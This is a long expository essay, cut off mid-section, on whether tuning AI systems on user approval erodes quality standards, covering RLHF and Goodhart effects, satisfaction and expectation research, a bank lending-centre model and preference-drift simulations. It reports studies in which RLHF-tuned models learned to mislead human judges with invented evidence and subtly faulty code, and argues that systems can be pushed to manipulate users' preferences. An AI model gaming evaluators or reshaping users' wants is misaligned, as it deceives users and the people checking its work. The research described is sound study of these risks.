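# Whether optimizing for user acceptance gradually lowers the standard being optimized

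## What acceptance measures and what a standard is

Companies that make AI assistants, translation software and recommendation feeds adjust their products according to what users accept. They count thumbs-up ratings, clicks and returning customers, and they keep the changes that raise the count. This guides them toward quality only as long as users' standards stay the same. If users get used to what they receive, a product can get worse while its approval rate stays the same.

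If users approve 80% of an assistant's answers and still approve 80% two years later, the answers may be as good as before. They may also have got worse while users became easier to please, or better while users became more demanding. The approval rate is the same in each case, so finding out which one happened requires measuring something else.

An acceptance signal is any record that a user took or approved an output, such as a thumbs-up, a click, a choice between two answers, or continued use. Delivered quality is how good the output is by a measure that does not depend on the user's approval, such as how much a reader understands or how many errors an expert counts. A standard is the lowest quality a given person would accept for a given purpose if they saw the output's faults.

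One person can hold several standards, because what counts as a fault depends on what the text is for. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a translation meant to convey how foreign the original is, for which a literal rendering may be what the client wants. A reader who approves a wrong answer because she missed the mistake has not lowered her standard, since she would still reject the answer if someone pointed the mistake out.

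### The claim

The worry is older than today's assistants. Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that the machine might pass because the person had become more like a computer. He argued that users who believe a program is intelligent adapt themselves to it, so its designers get less of the criticism that would have led them to improve it. In a passage from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, reprinted by The New Atlantis, he adds that people cannot tell whether a machine has become smarter or they have lowered their own standard of intelligence. Langdon Winner calls the wider pattern "reverse adaptation", which The Washington Spectator explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have.

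Not all of Lanier's examples fit his argument. He observes that people rearrange their finances to raise their credit scores, and so make the scoring software look authoritative. But a borrower who does this has changed her behaviour under pressure, and may think as badly of the score as she did before.

Put in a form that evidence can bear on, the claim has three links:

1. Developers tune a system on acceptance signals.
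2. Users' standards move toward what the system gives them. A change over time in the standard of the same people for the same purpose is standard drift.
3. The system, which developers now tune on the approval of people who ask for less, settles at a lower level of delivered quality.

Developers can tune on user approval for years without any user's standard changing. Quality can still suffer because of how they do the tuning.

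### Tuning on approval

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text. They ask people to rate its answers or choose the better of two. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Then they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model is used in place of people because human ratings at every step would cost too much. Developers can also use signals from ordinary use in this process, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it released and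 withdrew in April 2025.

Developers maximize a prediction of approval, and approval is only a stand-in for quality. Goodhart's law says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it their target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward.

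The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound to anyone who checks it on ordinary output. But a developer who fully optimizes the model for reward gets the odd answer every time. Average reward rises from about 0.55 to 0.64, while average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to 0.40. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a good fit to existing ratings as insufficient. The reward model also has to be right about the unusual outputs that optimization favors.

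Experiments show the same pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the learned reward keeps improving during training, while the stronger measure peaks and then declines.

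A proxy gap occurs when approval and delivered quality diverge while the user's standard stays the same. Wen and colleagues produced one in an experiment with human judges. They tuned small language models by RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Then they paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the output, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the tuning. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed.

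The tuned models had become better at making wrong answers look right. They backed them with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers to reading questions that judges accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and saw each question only once, so they had good reason to stay strict and little chance to get used to particular errors. Missed errors therefore explain the result much better than a lowered standard does.

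RLHF as developers usually apply it also treats a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences change, and that a system tuned on people's future satisfaction has an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. Training for her later satisfaction favours soothing her worries over urging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. The example is hypothetical, and one could say that Alice's purpose changed from health to comfort while her standard for each stayed the same. Still, it shows how tuning on her satisfaction could lead to this result even if no designer wanted her to eat badly.

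### Quality minus expectation

If users come to expect less, their satisfaction scores may not change. Marketing researchers have long modelled satisfaction as depending on what people expected and how far the product departed from it. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) tested such a model in a field study of a flu inoculation. In *SERVQUAL*, Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988) built a questionnaire on a similar comparison. Customers rate what firms in an industry ought to offer (E), then what one firm provides (P), and perceived quality is the difference, Q = P − E.

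If satisfaction is quality minus expectation, both measured on a 100-point scale, an assistant that delivers 90 to users who expect 85 scores 5. An assistant that delivers 70 to users who expect 65 also scores 5, although its quality is 20 points lower. The score can also stay at 5 when an assistant improves from 90 to 100, if rival products teach users to expect 95.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) varied what users expected of a service while keeping its quality constant. Participants planned a trip by chatting with what they thought was an AI, but trained customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing what each participant had read beforehand. Some participants had read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd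 executive. Those who had read descriptions of a less competent bot expected lower usability (2.41 against 3.10 on a five-point scale). Afterwards they rated the service higher (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42).

That is the effect the subtraction predicts, but smaller, since a gap of 0.69 in expectation became a gap of 0.44 in the usability ratings. High expectations sometimes make the experience seem better instead. Participants who expected a warm bot were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards, and Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had read a good review of a system rated it higher.

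In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) increased acceptance by preparing people for mistakes. Their email assistant for detecting meeting requests was right half the time, while people expected about 75%. The researchers tried stating the accuracy beforehand, explaining the detection with examples, and letting users adjust its sensitivity. These measures raised acceptance in the version tuned to avoid false alarms, though the assistant was no more accurate. Product teams have a commercial reason to do the same. Microsoft warns in its design guidance *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* that unrealistic expectations can lead people to abandon a product.

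An honest warning about a product lowers a user's forecast of how it will perform, which is different from her standard for how it should perform. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish research on satisfaction, which takes "expectations" to mean what customers think a firm *would* do, from their own questionnaire, which measures what customers think it *should* do. A user who has learnt that her assistant misses half her meetings is no longer surprised when it does. She may rate it more kindly as a result, but still drop it at once for a product that catches them all. Scores can therefore stay steady while quality falls, even if no user's standard has dropped.

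Medical researchers face a related problem, which they call response shift, in questionnaires about quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, with 10 as the worst pain imaginable. After suffering renal colic, which is far more painful, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. The back pain has not changed, but the patient's internal scale has, a process they call recalibration. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* explains that two ratings cannot be validly compared if recalibration happens between them. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, found evidence of recalibration in ten, including patients who lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. The parallel with software users is limited, because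 they can often switch to different software, while patients cannot exchange their illness for another.

### Other reasons for rising acceptance

When acceptance rises, or holds steady while quality falls, a lower standard is one explanation among several. The others are these:

- Unnoticed errors (the proxy gap): a reader approves a fluent translation that reverses the meaning of a sentence she cannot check.
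- A less demanding purpose: someone who wants only the main content of a foreign news story (gisting) accepts raw machine translation, with no human correction, and would refuse it for a contract.
- No alternative: an employee uses the one assistant her firm allows.
- Greater skill at reading flawed output: a regular user learns that the software mangles pronouns and corrects them in her head.
- A different set of users: the demanding customers leave, and the approval rate among the rest goes up.
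- Real improvement: the answers contain fewer mistakes.

The features that users favour can also change, which is called preference drift. For example, users may come to prefer bulleted answers to paragraphs. Such a change may or may not involve a lower standard.

People keep using a tool when they are satisfied with it, but also when they have nothing better, when the task is undemanding, or when they cannot see its errors. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, infers from the millions of people who use machine translation every day that they "must already be satisfied" with its quality, since otherwise they would stop. His chapter also contains reasons to doubt this inference. He writes that in many uses, speed or cost rules out a human translator. He also warns that neural systems sometimes produce a perfect sentence that does not translate the source at all, and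 that a careless proofreader may let it through.

*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) reports growing acceptance of "good enough" quality in commercial translation and attributes it to clients who trade quality for lower cost and faster delivery. These clients may know exactly what is wrong with the text. Others do not, and the paper cautions that satisfaction may not reflect quality when users lack expertise in translation.

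### A test for a fallen standard

To distinguish standard drift from other causes of a change in acceptance, a study needs the same people to judge the same items for the same purpose before and after a period of exposure, with a better alternative available on the same terms both times. Keeping the people and purpose constant rules out a change in who is judging and a switch to less demanding work. Using the same items rules out real improvement, since a saved answer cannot have improved. Offering the alternative separates people who are content with a flawed item from people who accept it because they have no other choice.

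That alternative should be an outside reference, meaning one the system does not produce, such as a competitor's output, an expert panel's verdict or human-made text. If researchers compared the system only with itself, both sides could decline together.

Two of the rival explanations can still survive. People may miss the errors, which marking the faults in both rounds would address. They may also have become better at reading flawed text, which a comprehension test would detect. Someone who now understands more of the same bad translation has a sound reason to tolerate it. The telling result would be a person who rejects a draft with its faults marked in favour of a better version, then, after a year with the assistant, accepts the same marked draft with the better version still beside it.

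Medicine uses a similar design called the then-test. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* used it with patients six months after surgery for glioma, a brain tumour. The patients rated their present health, then gave a new rating of their health at the start of the study. A nurse stressed that they should not try to remember and copy their old answers. The difference between the original and new ratings of that starting point is the estimate of recalibration. The test's weakness is that it relies on memory, and Vanier and colleagues note that people who believe they have changed may reconstruct the past to match. Researchers who study software can avoid most of this problem by showing people the software's answer from last year and asking them to judge it again.

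## Models in which expectations follow what is delivered

The idea that people come to expect what they receive has a simple mathematical form, which economists call adaptive expectations. After each experience, a person revises her expectation by a fixed fraction of the gap between what she expected and what she got:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (delivered quality − old expectation)

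Suppose she expects 80 points of quality from an assistant, receives 70, and each time moves her expectation a fifth of the way toward what she received (a = 0.2). After the first round she expects 78. If the assistant keeps delivering 70, she expects about 71 after ten rounds and is hardly disappointed any more.

The same formula can describe how people revise either their forecasts or their standards, but the evidence is much stronger for forecasts.

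### Aspiration levels

The economist Herbert Simon gave an early account of a standard that changes over time in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people usually look for an option that is good enough rather than comparing every option to find the best. For example, someone selling a house sets the lowest price she will accept that day. If any offer exceeds it, she sells to the highest bidder. Otherwise, she keeps the house and sets a new price the next day.

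Simon called the threshold for "good enough" the aspiration level. He suggested that it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they have trouble finding any. Repeated failure lowers the threshold until something passes, which explains why searches end. He described the principle as vague and offered no measurements of it.

Simon wrote that a searcher can also respond to failure by looking at more options, and that more persistent searchers rely more on this and less on lowering their aspirations. A user who gets a bad answer can likewise put up with it or try a different assistant. On Simon's account, her standard is least likely to fall when switching assistants is easy.

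Richard Cyert and James March turned the idea into an equation for companies in 1963. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, give it as

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

where A is the company's target, P its own performance, C the performance of comparable companies, and the three weights add up to 1. Take a company that aimed for sales of 100, reached 90, and saw its rivals reach 110. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 50 + 27 + 22 = 99. Its own poor year pulls the target down and its rivals' good year nearly cancels that out.

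Researchers have found this kind of adjustment in real and simulated organizations. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups playing the top managers of simulated companies. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, report that such controlled studies supported a model in which the next target depends on the last target and on how far performance was above or below it. They found both effects in a working company.

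The weights vary with circumstances. Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets that publicly traded American firms wrote into managers' pay between 2006 and 2016. In unstable markets, firms gave more weight to their own recent results and their rivals' results, and less to the old target. In more complex environments, they gave more weight to their own recent results and less to both the old target and their rivals' results. The second pattern is worrying because a firm that looks mostly at its own results has little to stop its target from drifting down with them. But these studies are at best an analogy for the least a reader will accept from a translation, because a sales target is a goal that managers negotiate and write down.

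### Forecasts and minimums in service research

The marketing paper *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality* (Boulding, Kalra and colleagues, 1993) models customers who hold two expectations about a service encounter, one about what *will* happen and one about what *should* happen. The model is "Bayesian-like" in that customers judge a firm's quality by combining these prior expectations with their latest experience of the firm. The researchers tested it in a laboratory experiment that followed people over time and then in a field survey.

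The two expectations had opposite effects on perceived quality. According to the summary in *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Customer Satisfaction* (Meirovich and Little, 2013), people who expected good service saw the same service as better, while people who thought they should get good service saw it as worse. Boulding and colleagues concluded that firms ought to raise customers' "will" expectations and lower their "should" expectations. Taken literally, this means lowering customers' standards. Meirovich and Little doubt that this advice holds widely, because a favourable forecast stops helping once the service clearly falls short of it.

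Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman (1993), in *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service*, divided the "should" side further. They ran 16 focus groups in five American cities with customers of insurers, hotels, car and equipment repairers, and truck-rental firms. Customers described the service they hoped for, which the paper calls desired service, and a lower level they would accept, which it calls adequate service. The range between the two is the zone of tolerance. If a customer hopes for a repair within a day and will accept three days, a two-day repair falls inside her zone.

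Adequate service is close to what "standard" means here, and Zeithaml and colleagues propose that it moves easily. One participant said that "your expectations don't change but your tolerance changes". The desired level is steadier and tends to rise with experience. Two of their 17 propositions bear directly on drift:

- Customers who believe they could get better service elsewhere have a higher minimum.
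- Customers who predict poor service have a lower minimum.

If the second proposition is right, a provider can lower its customers' standards by being reliably bad. The first proposition is harder to interpret. A business insurance customer said that with few options "you have to effectively settle for less". Zeithaml and colleagues count this as a lower adequate level, but the customer may have settled because she had no alternative, without lowering her standard.

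Their interviews also contain evidence against drift. A car-repair customer said he would be understanding about a first failure but more impatient the second time. Under simple adaptive expectations, a second failure would make him more tolerant. Participants were also less forgiving of errors and broken promises than of other shortcomings, and for some attributes a customer may have no zone of tolerance.

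The focus groups produced propositions that other researchers had to test. Dean (2004), in *Rethinking customer expectations of service quality*, surveyed 289 customers of an Australian insurer and 325 business customers of a bank about the companies' call centres. Call centres are a good test because customers might well expect little from them. In both groups, the minimum level of service that customers would accept was very high and did not depend on the level they predicted.

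Meirovich and Little attribute Dean's result to whether diners blame the restaurant for slow service. Diners accept a longer wait when a restaurant is busy because they know the staff cannot help it. When the restaurant is at fault, they learn to predict slow service but do not lower the minimum they will accept. The explanation is plausible, but Meirovich and Little proposed it after the result was known. If it is right, users who think that "AI just makes mistakes" would lower their standards more than users who blame a company for careless work.

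A survey like Dean's compares customers with each other, so it would miss a slow fall in everyone's minimum. Studies over longer periods mostly track what customers predict they will get. Johnson, Anderson and Fornell's *Rational and Adaptive Performance Expectations in a Customer Satisfaction Framework* (1995) found support for adaptive expectations in Swedish satisfaction data, but it measured market-level expectations of product performance. *The consumer's expectation formation process over time* (2008) reports on university students surveyed three times in a year about their education. The students' "should" level was distinct from their "will" level, and higher.

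Standards have often risen over decades. Meirovich and Little cite company websites and airbags as examples. Airbags once delighted car buyers, who now take them for granted. Meirovich and Little attribute the rise to new technology and competition, among other causes. In these cases, customers kept seeing something better.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A user's standard, s, moves a fraction a of the way toward a mix of two things. One is an outside reference, R, such as human-made text or a competitor's product, which has weight k. The other is delivered quality, q, which has weight 1 − k. The provider always delivers m points less than the user's standard. In each round:

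q = s − m

new s = s + a × [kR + (1 − k)q − s]

This is Cyert and March's equation with different symbols. It weights the old standard by 1 − a, delivered quality by a(1 − k), and the outside reference by ak.

Suppose the standard starts at 100, a = 0.2, m = 5, and the user has no outside reference (k = 0). The provider delivers 95, and the user closes a fifth of the five-point gap, so her standard falls to 99. The provider then delivers 94, and her standard falls to 98. After 20 such rounds, her standard is 80 and the provider delivers 75. Quality has been five points below her standard in every round, so a satisfaction score that measures this difference would not have changed.

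Nothing in these equations stops the fall. An outside reference does. With R = 100, the reference pulls the standard up by an amount proportional to k(R − s), and the provider pulls it down by an amount proportional to (1 − k)m. The standard settles where the two are equal:

s = R − m(1 − k)/k

| Weight on the outside reference (k) | Standard after 20 rounds | Standard in the long run | Delivered quality in the long run |
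|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | keeps falling | keeps falling |
| 0.25 | 90.4 | 85 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 95 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Even a modest outside reference turns an endless decline into a limited one. A very weak one helps much less, and with k = 0.1 the standard ends up at 55. The two kinds of decline are also hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, the standard is 95 with no reference and 96.6 with k = 0.25, a difference few surveys could detect.

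The reference has to be independent of the provider. If R is the quality of a rival's product and it falls with the provider's, so that R always equals q, the standard drops by one point per round whatever the value of k. A newspaper's copy desk can serve as a reference for writers, and human-written data can serve as one for a model in training, but only while their standards stay independent of what the writers or the model produce.

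Adaptation by itself can move the standard up or down. If the provider delivers five points above the standard and k = 0, the standard rises by a point a round and reaches 120 after 20 rounds. A company that competes by exceeding expectations makes its customers harder to please. The direction depends only on the sign of m, and the model assumes a value for m.

A positive m is harder to justify than it seems, because a provider that stays below a user's standard should lose her. If she stays because she doesn't notice the faults, the product seems good enough to her and she has no disappointment to adapt to. For her standard to fall in the way the model describes, she has to notice the shortfall and keep using the product anyway, perhaps because it is cheap or because she has no alternative. If the provider stays inside her zone of tolerance, it delivers more than her minimum, and simple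 adaptation would raise that minimum.

Mere exposure could still change what looks normal to a user, even if she notices no faults. The model doesn't cover this effect, so finding out whether it happens takes experiments.

### Adjustment in one direction only

In the model so far, the user lowers her standard after a bad experience as readily as she raises it after a good one. Simon thought upward and downward adjustments probably differ, though he did not say which would be easier. If people adjust only downward, standards will fall even if quality is right on average.

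Suppose delivered quality alternates between five points below the user's standard and five points above it, with a = 0.2 and no outside reference. If the user adjusts in both directions, her standard falls by a point in one round and recovers in the next. If she adjusts only downward, it falls by a point every second round and drops from 100 to 90 after 20 rounds, even though the provider never aimed below her standard.

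This decline continues only because the provider keeps lowering quality to match the falling standard. If quality instead alternates between 95 and 105 indefinitely, the downward-only user's standard falls toward 95, the lowest quality she receives, but no further.

An outside reference limits the decline here too, though the limit is disappointingly low. With R = 100 and k = 0.25, and quality again swinging five points either side of the downward-only user's standard, that standard settles at 85. It would settle at the same level in half the time if the provider always delivered five points below it.

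If expectations adjust only upward, the standard instead climbs ten points in 20 rounds on the same fluctuating quality. Service research on customers leans toward this upward pattern. Meirovich and Little write that customers' forecasts rise and fall with experience, while their beliefs about what a provider should offer tend to grow. The best evidence for downward adjustment comes from bank employees.

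### The lending centre

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) presents a formal model of how service firms let quality slip, fitted to a consumer-lending centre at the British bank NatWest. The study used interviews, observation, the centre's records and statistical estimates from 50 weekly data points.

Staff at the centre processed loan orders. Each order took some amount of time, T, and the staff had a sense of how much time an order ought to take, T*. This desired time per order is the service standard in the model. When orders pile up faster than staff can handle them, which the researchers call high work pressure, employees can work longer hours or spend less time on each order. If they cut the time, their idea of the proper time begins to follow:

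rate of change of T* = (T − T*) / τ

The time constant τ determines how quickly this happens. If T stays fixed, about 63% of the gap closes in one time constant. This is the adaptive expectations model again, with employees in place of customers and 1/τ in place of a.

Oliva and Sterman found that the desired time per order fell when work pressure was high, with a time constant of about 19 weeks, but did not increase when pressure was low. So employees who had hurried through a busy period came to think of that pace as normal, even after the work slowed down.

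Suppose staff think an order deserves 60 minutes, but a rush of applications leaves them only 54 for half a year. With a 19-week time constant, the desired time falls to about 55.5 minutes by the end of that period. If staff adjusted upward at the same speed, another half-year at 60 minutes would bring the desired time back to 58.9, but with no upward revision it would stay at 55.5.

Managers can then unintentionally make the loss permanent. If they plan staffing from the desired time per order, they will hire for 925 hours of work to handle 1,000 orders a week, down from 1,000 hours. Employees will then have less than 60 minutes for each order even in an ordinary week, and the next rush will start with less time per order. No one sees a shortage, because the time that staff think they need has fallen along with the time they have.

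In Oliva and Sterman's simulations, temporary imbalances between service demand and capacity permanently lowered the service standard and reduced revenue. This was caused by a combination of ordinary rules for how staff divide their effort, how managers set capacity and overtime, and how the quality standard adjusts.

They also used the model to explore policies for preventing the erosion. The mechanism suggests that managers could limit it by keeping spare capacity. In the made-up case, enough extra staff to allow 57 minutes per order during the rush would leave the desired time at about 57.8 minutes. Managers could also set the proper time per order by a measure that does not depend on recent practice, which would stop the erosion even if staff still had to hurry. Overtime protects the time per order for a while but tires the staff. Hiring after the rush does less, because by then the lower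 standard has reduced the number of people who seem necessary.

Time per order measures effort, so it can fall because loan officers cut corners or because practice lets them do equally good work faster. Corner-cutting fits better here, because the erosion appeared under high pressure, and practice should shorten the job in quiet weeks too. The finding that standards never recovered is less certain, because it comes from 50 weeks at one centre, and a slow recovery would be hard to see unless many of those weeks were quiet.

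The employees' own standard fell. The model includes an equation for customers' expectations, but Oliva and Sterman assumed those expectations were constant, and the centre had no useful measure of customer satisfaction. So the study is good evidence that a provider's idea of acceptable work can erode, but it is not direct evidence of whether borrowers noticed the difference or, if they did, whether they minded or grew used to it.

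The figure used to motivate the paper suggests that American customers did mind. According to the published abstract, the American Customer Satisfaction Index for services fell to 69.4% in 2000, five percentage points below its 1994 level. If customers had fully adapted to declining service, their satisfaction should have held steady, as it does in the worked example. Their expectations therefore either lagged behind a real decline in service or rose faster than service improved.

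## Models of AI systems retrained on users' choices

At the lending centre, managers and staff decided how much work each order got. A company that retrains its AI on what users pick gives users part of that decision. If users' choices depend on what they have got used to, the system and its users can keep changing each other. Researchers have modelled this loop mathematically, at first with users whose preferences never change.

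### Selection with fixed preferences

The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains only Midjourney pictures that users enlarged. A model trained on it therefore learns from pictures that users chose over the alternatives.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model a generator that is repeatedly retrained on users' choices. In each round, the generator produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. Users are more likely to pick candidates they like more. Although nobody builds a reward model and the training data leave out the rejected candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward, meaning how much users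 like the output, rises until the generator produces only what they like best.

With a very large number of candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one RLHF run with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model, so each additional round corresponds to a weaker penalty.

Repeated retraining on users' choices reduces variety, even if users have only a mild preference. Suppose people shown outputs A and B choose B 55% of the time, a reward gap of 0.2. If users choose from many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of B by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If A and B start out equally common, B makes up 55% of the output after one round, 88% after ten and 98% after twenty, so people who liked A nearly as much will rarely see it.

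Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. An image-recognition program stood in for the user and favoured pictures that it classified as airplanes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 for retraining. Airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run the program favoured pictures of any class that it could classify with high confidence. The mix of classes still grew more uneven, because the program's confidence was higher for some classes than for others.

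When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The paper also proves a limit on how far the output can move from the real data, but only for some mixtures of real and synthetic data. When users choose among four pictures, the proof applies if less than a quarter of the training data is synthetic.

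### When preferences move too

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences change in response to the output. Each round of their model has three steps.

1. **Choice.** A user sees several candidates and picks one. The reward r(x) of an output x measures how well its features match her preference weights, w. Her chance of picking x is proportional to e^(τ·r(x)), where τ is the sharpness of her choices. At a high τ she nearly always picks the best match.

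2. **Retraining.** The company trains the next model on a mixture of users' picks and reference data, such as real photographs:

   new share of x = (1 − η) × reference share of x + η × current share of x × H(x)

Here η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks, and H(x) is the factor by which selection raises or lowers the share of x. With very many candidates, H(x) is e^(τ·r(x)) divided by its average over the model's current output.

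3. **Preference update.** The user's weights move a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new output:

   new w = (1 − β) × w + β × average features

The third step has the same form as adaptive expectations, applied to what people like instead of how much quality they expect.

In a simple example, two kinds of output, A and B, have no features in common, so the reward of each is its preference weight. Each initially makes up half of the output, the weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, τ is 1, and the company uses no reference data (η = 1). Then e^0.4 is 1.492 and e^0.6 is 1.822, and their average is 1.657. The new share of A is 0.5 × 1.492 / 1.657 = 0.45, and that of B is 0.55.

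If β is 0.1, the weight on B then becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.595. Her preference for B has got slightly weaker, because the output was more evenly balanced than her taste. It gets stronger only once B dominates what she sees:

| Rounds | Share of B, fixed preferences | Share of B, moving preferences | Gap between the moving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 0.19 |
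| 5 | 73% | 73% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 88% | 93% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.79 |

After twenty rounds, B has almost completely replaced A whether or not the user's preferences change. The two cases differ more in the user herself, whose chance of choosing B over A rises from 55% to 69% if her preferences change. This is preference drift, and we can't yet conclude from it whether B is better or worse than A.

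Wei and colleagues call the takeover by one output "winner lock-in". They show that without reference data, a system that has settled on any single output can stay there. For example, a model that makes only airplanes for users who want only airplanes will not change, and the same is true for frogs. Their proof that the system moves toward such a state covers only the last stretch of a takeover. For outputs with no features in common, it requires the winner to make up at least 87.5% of the output already and users' preferences to be close to it. The evidence that a small early lead can grow into a large one comes from calculations like the one above and from simulations.

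### Mixing in reference data

Reference data change the outcome because they keep adding back what selection removes. Wei and colleagues prove that if the share of synthetic data, η, is small enough, the system ends up in the same state wherever the model and its users began.

In the two-output example, suppose half of each training set is reference data with equal amounts of A and B. If the user's preferences are fixed, B settles at about 55% of the output. If her preferences shift with the output, her preference for B slowly fades, and A and B each return to 50%. The reference data affect what the AI system shows her and so, in this model, what she likes, even though she never sees the data directly.

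Whoever picks the reference data therefore has some control over users' tastes. Wei and colleagues treat that choice as a design problem. In one simulation, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, and they made up high collection costs for those classes. A balanced reference set missed the target for all four classes when half of the training data was synthetic. It met the target when the synthetic share was 20%, at a cost of 65,600 units. A reference set made up almost entirely of those four classes met the target with a synthetic share of 67%, at a cost of 44,043 units.

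Reference data protect less well against hostile users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments on the same photographs in which some selections were malicious. Adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage.

### The airplane experiment

Wei and colleagues also ran the full loop with a real image generator. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, a formula simulating users' choices selected 5,000, and the researchers briefly retrained the generator on those. When the simulated users started out caring only about airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out caring only about cats, cats became dominant instead. In a similar test on news text with the small language model GPT-2, sports stories exceeded 90% by round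 ten.

No human users took part, so the experiment cannot show whether people's preferences would move this way. It is also weak evidence about what happens if they do. The adaptation rate β was 0.01, so about 82% (0.99^20) of the starting preference remained after 20 rounds. The simulated users also started with the strongest preference for airplanes that the model allows, so drift could only weaken it. When the researchers raised β to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly.

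The equations predict that airplanes will take over before preference drift has had time to matter. At the sharpness of 5 used in the experiment, airplanes should go from 10% to about 94% in one round. The real generator changed more slowly, presumably because each round kept half of the candidates and retrained the generator only briefly. Ferbach and colleagues had already produced an airplane takeover without preference drift.

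The runs with reference data are more encouraging. When only 10% of the training data was synthetic, the classes stayed almost equally common for all 20 rounds, whether the simulated users initially wanted airplanes or cats. But about 82% of each starting preference remained, so the two sets of users still had very different preferences at the end. The runs therefore support the prediction that the output converges, but do not test the prediction about preferences.

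The proof also explains little of the stability in the experiment. Its condition is η(Lp + 2Lw) < 1, where Lp and Lw are upper limits on how strongly retraining responds to changes in the output and in preferences:

Lp = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ))

Lw = 2τ × e^(4τ)

At a sharpness of 5, these come to about 0.97 billion and 4.85 billion, so the condition allows a synthetic share of only about one in ten billion. The share that was stable in practice was a billion times larger. Even at a sharpness of 1, the condition allows a share of less than 0.3%. Wei and colleagues describe their limits as worst cases, and a system can be stable without meeting them. For a company deciding how much human-made data to use, the simulations are a better guide than the theorem, though they cover only a few small models.

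### Other ways preferences might move

Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which AI writing tools shifted people's opinions, but they assume the form and speed of the drift in their model, and other assumptions lead to different results.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a recommendation feed with a fixed catalogue. They represent a user's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. Her rating of an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Each item she consumes turns her taste toward it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it:

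new taste = taste + step size × rating × item, rescaled to length 1

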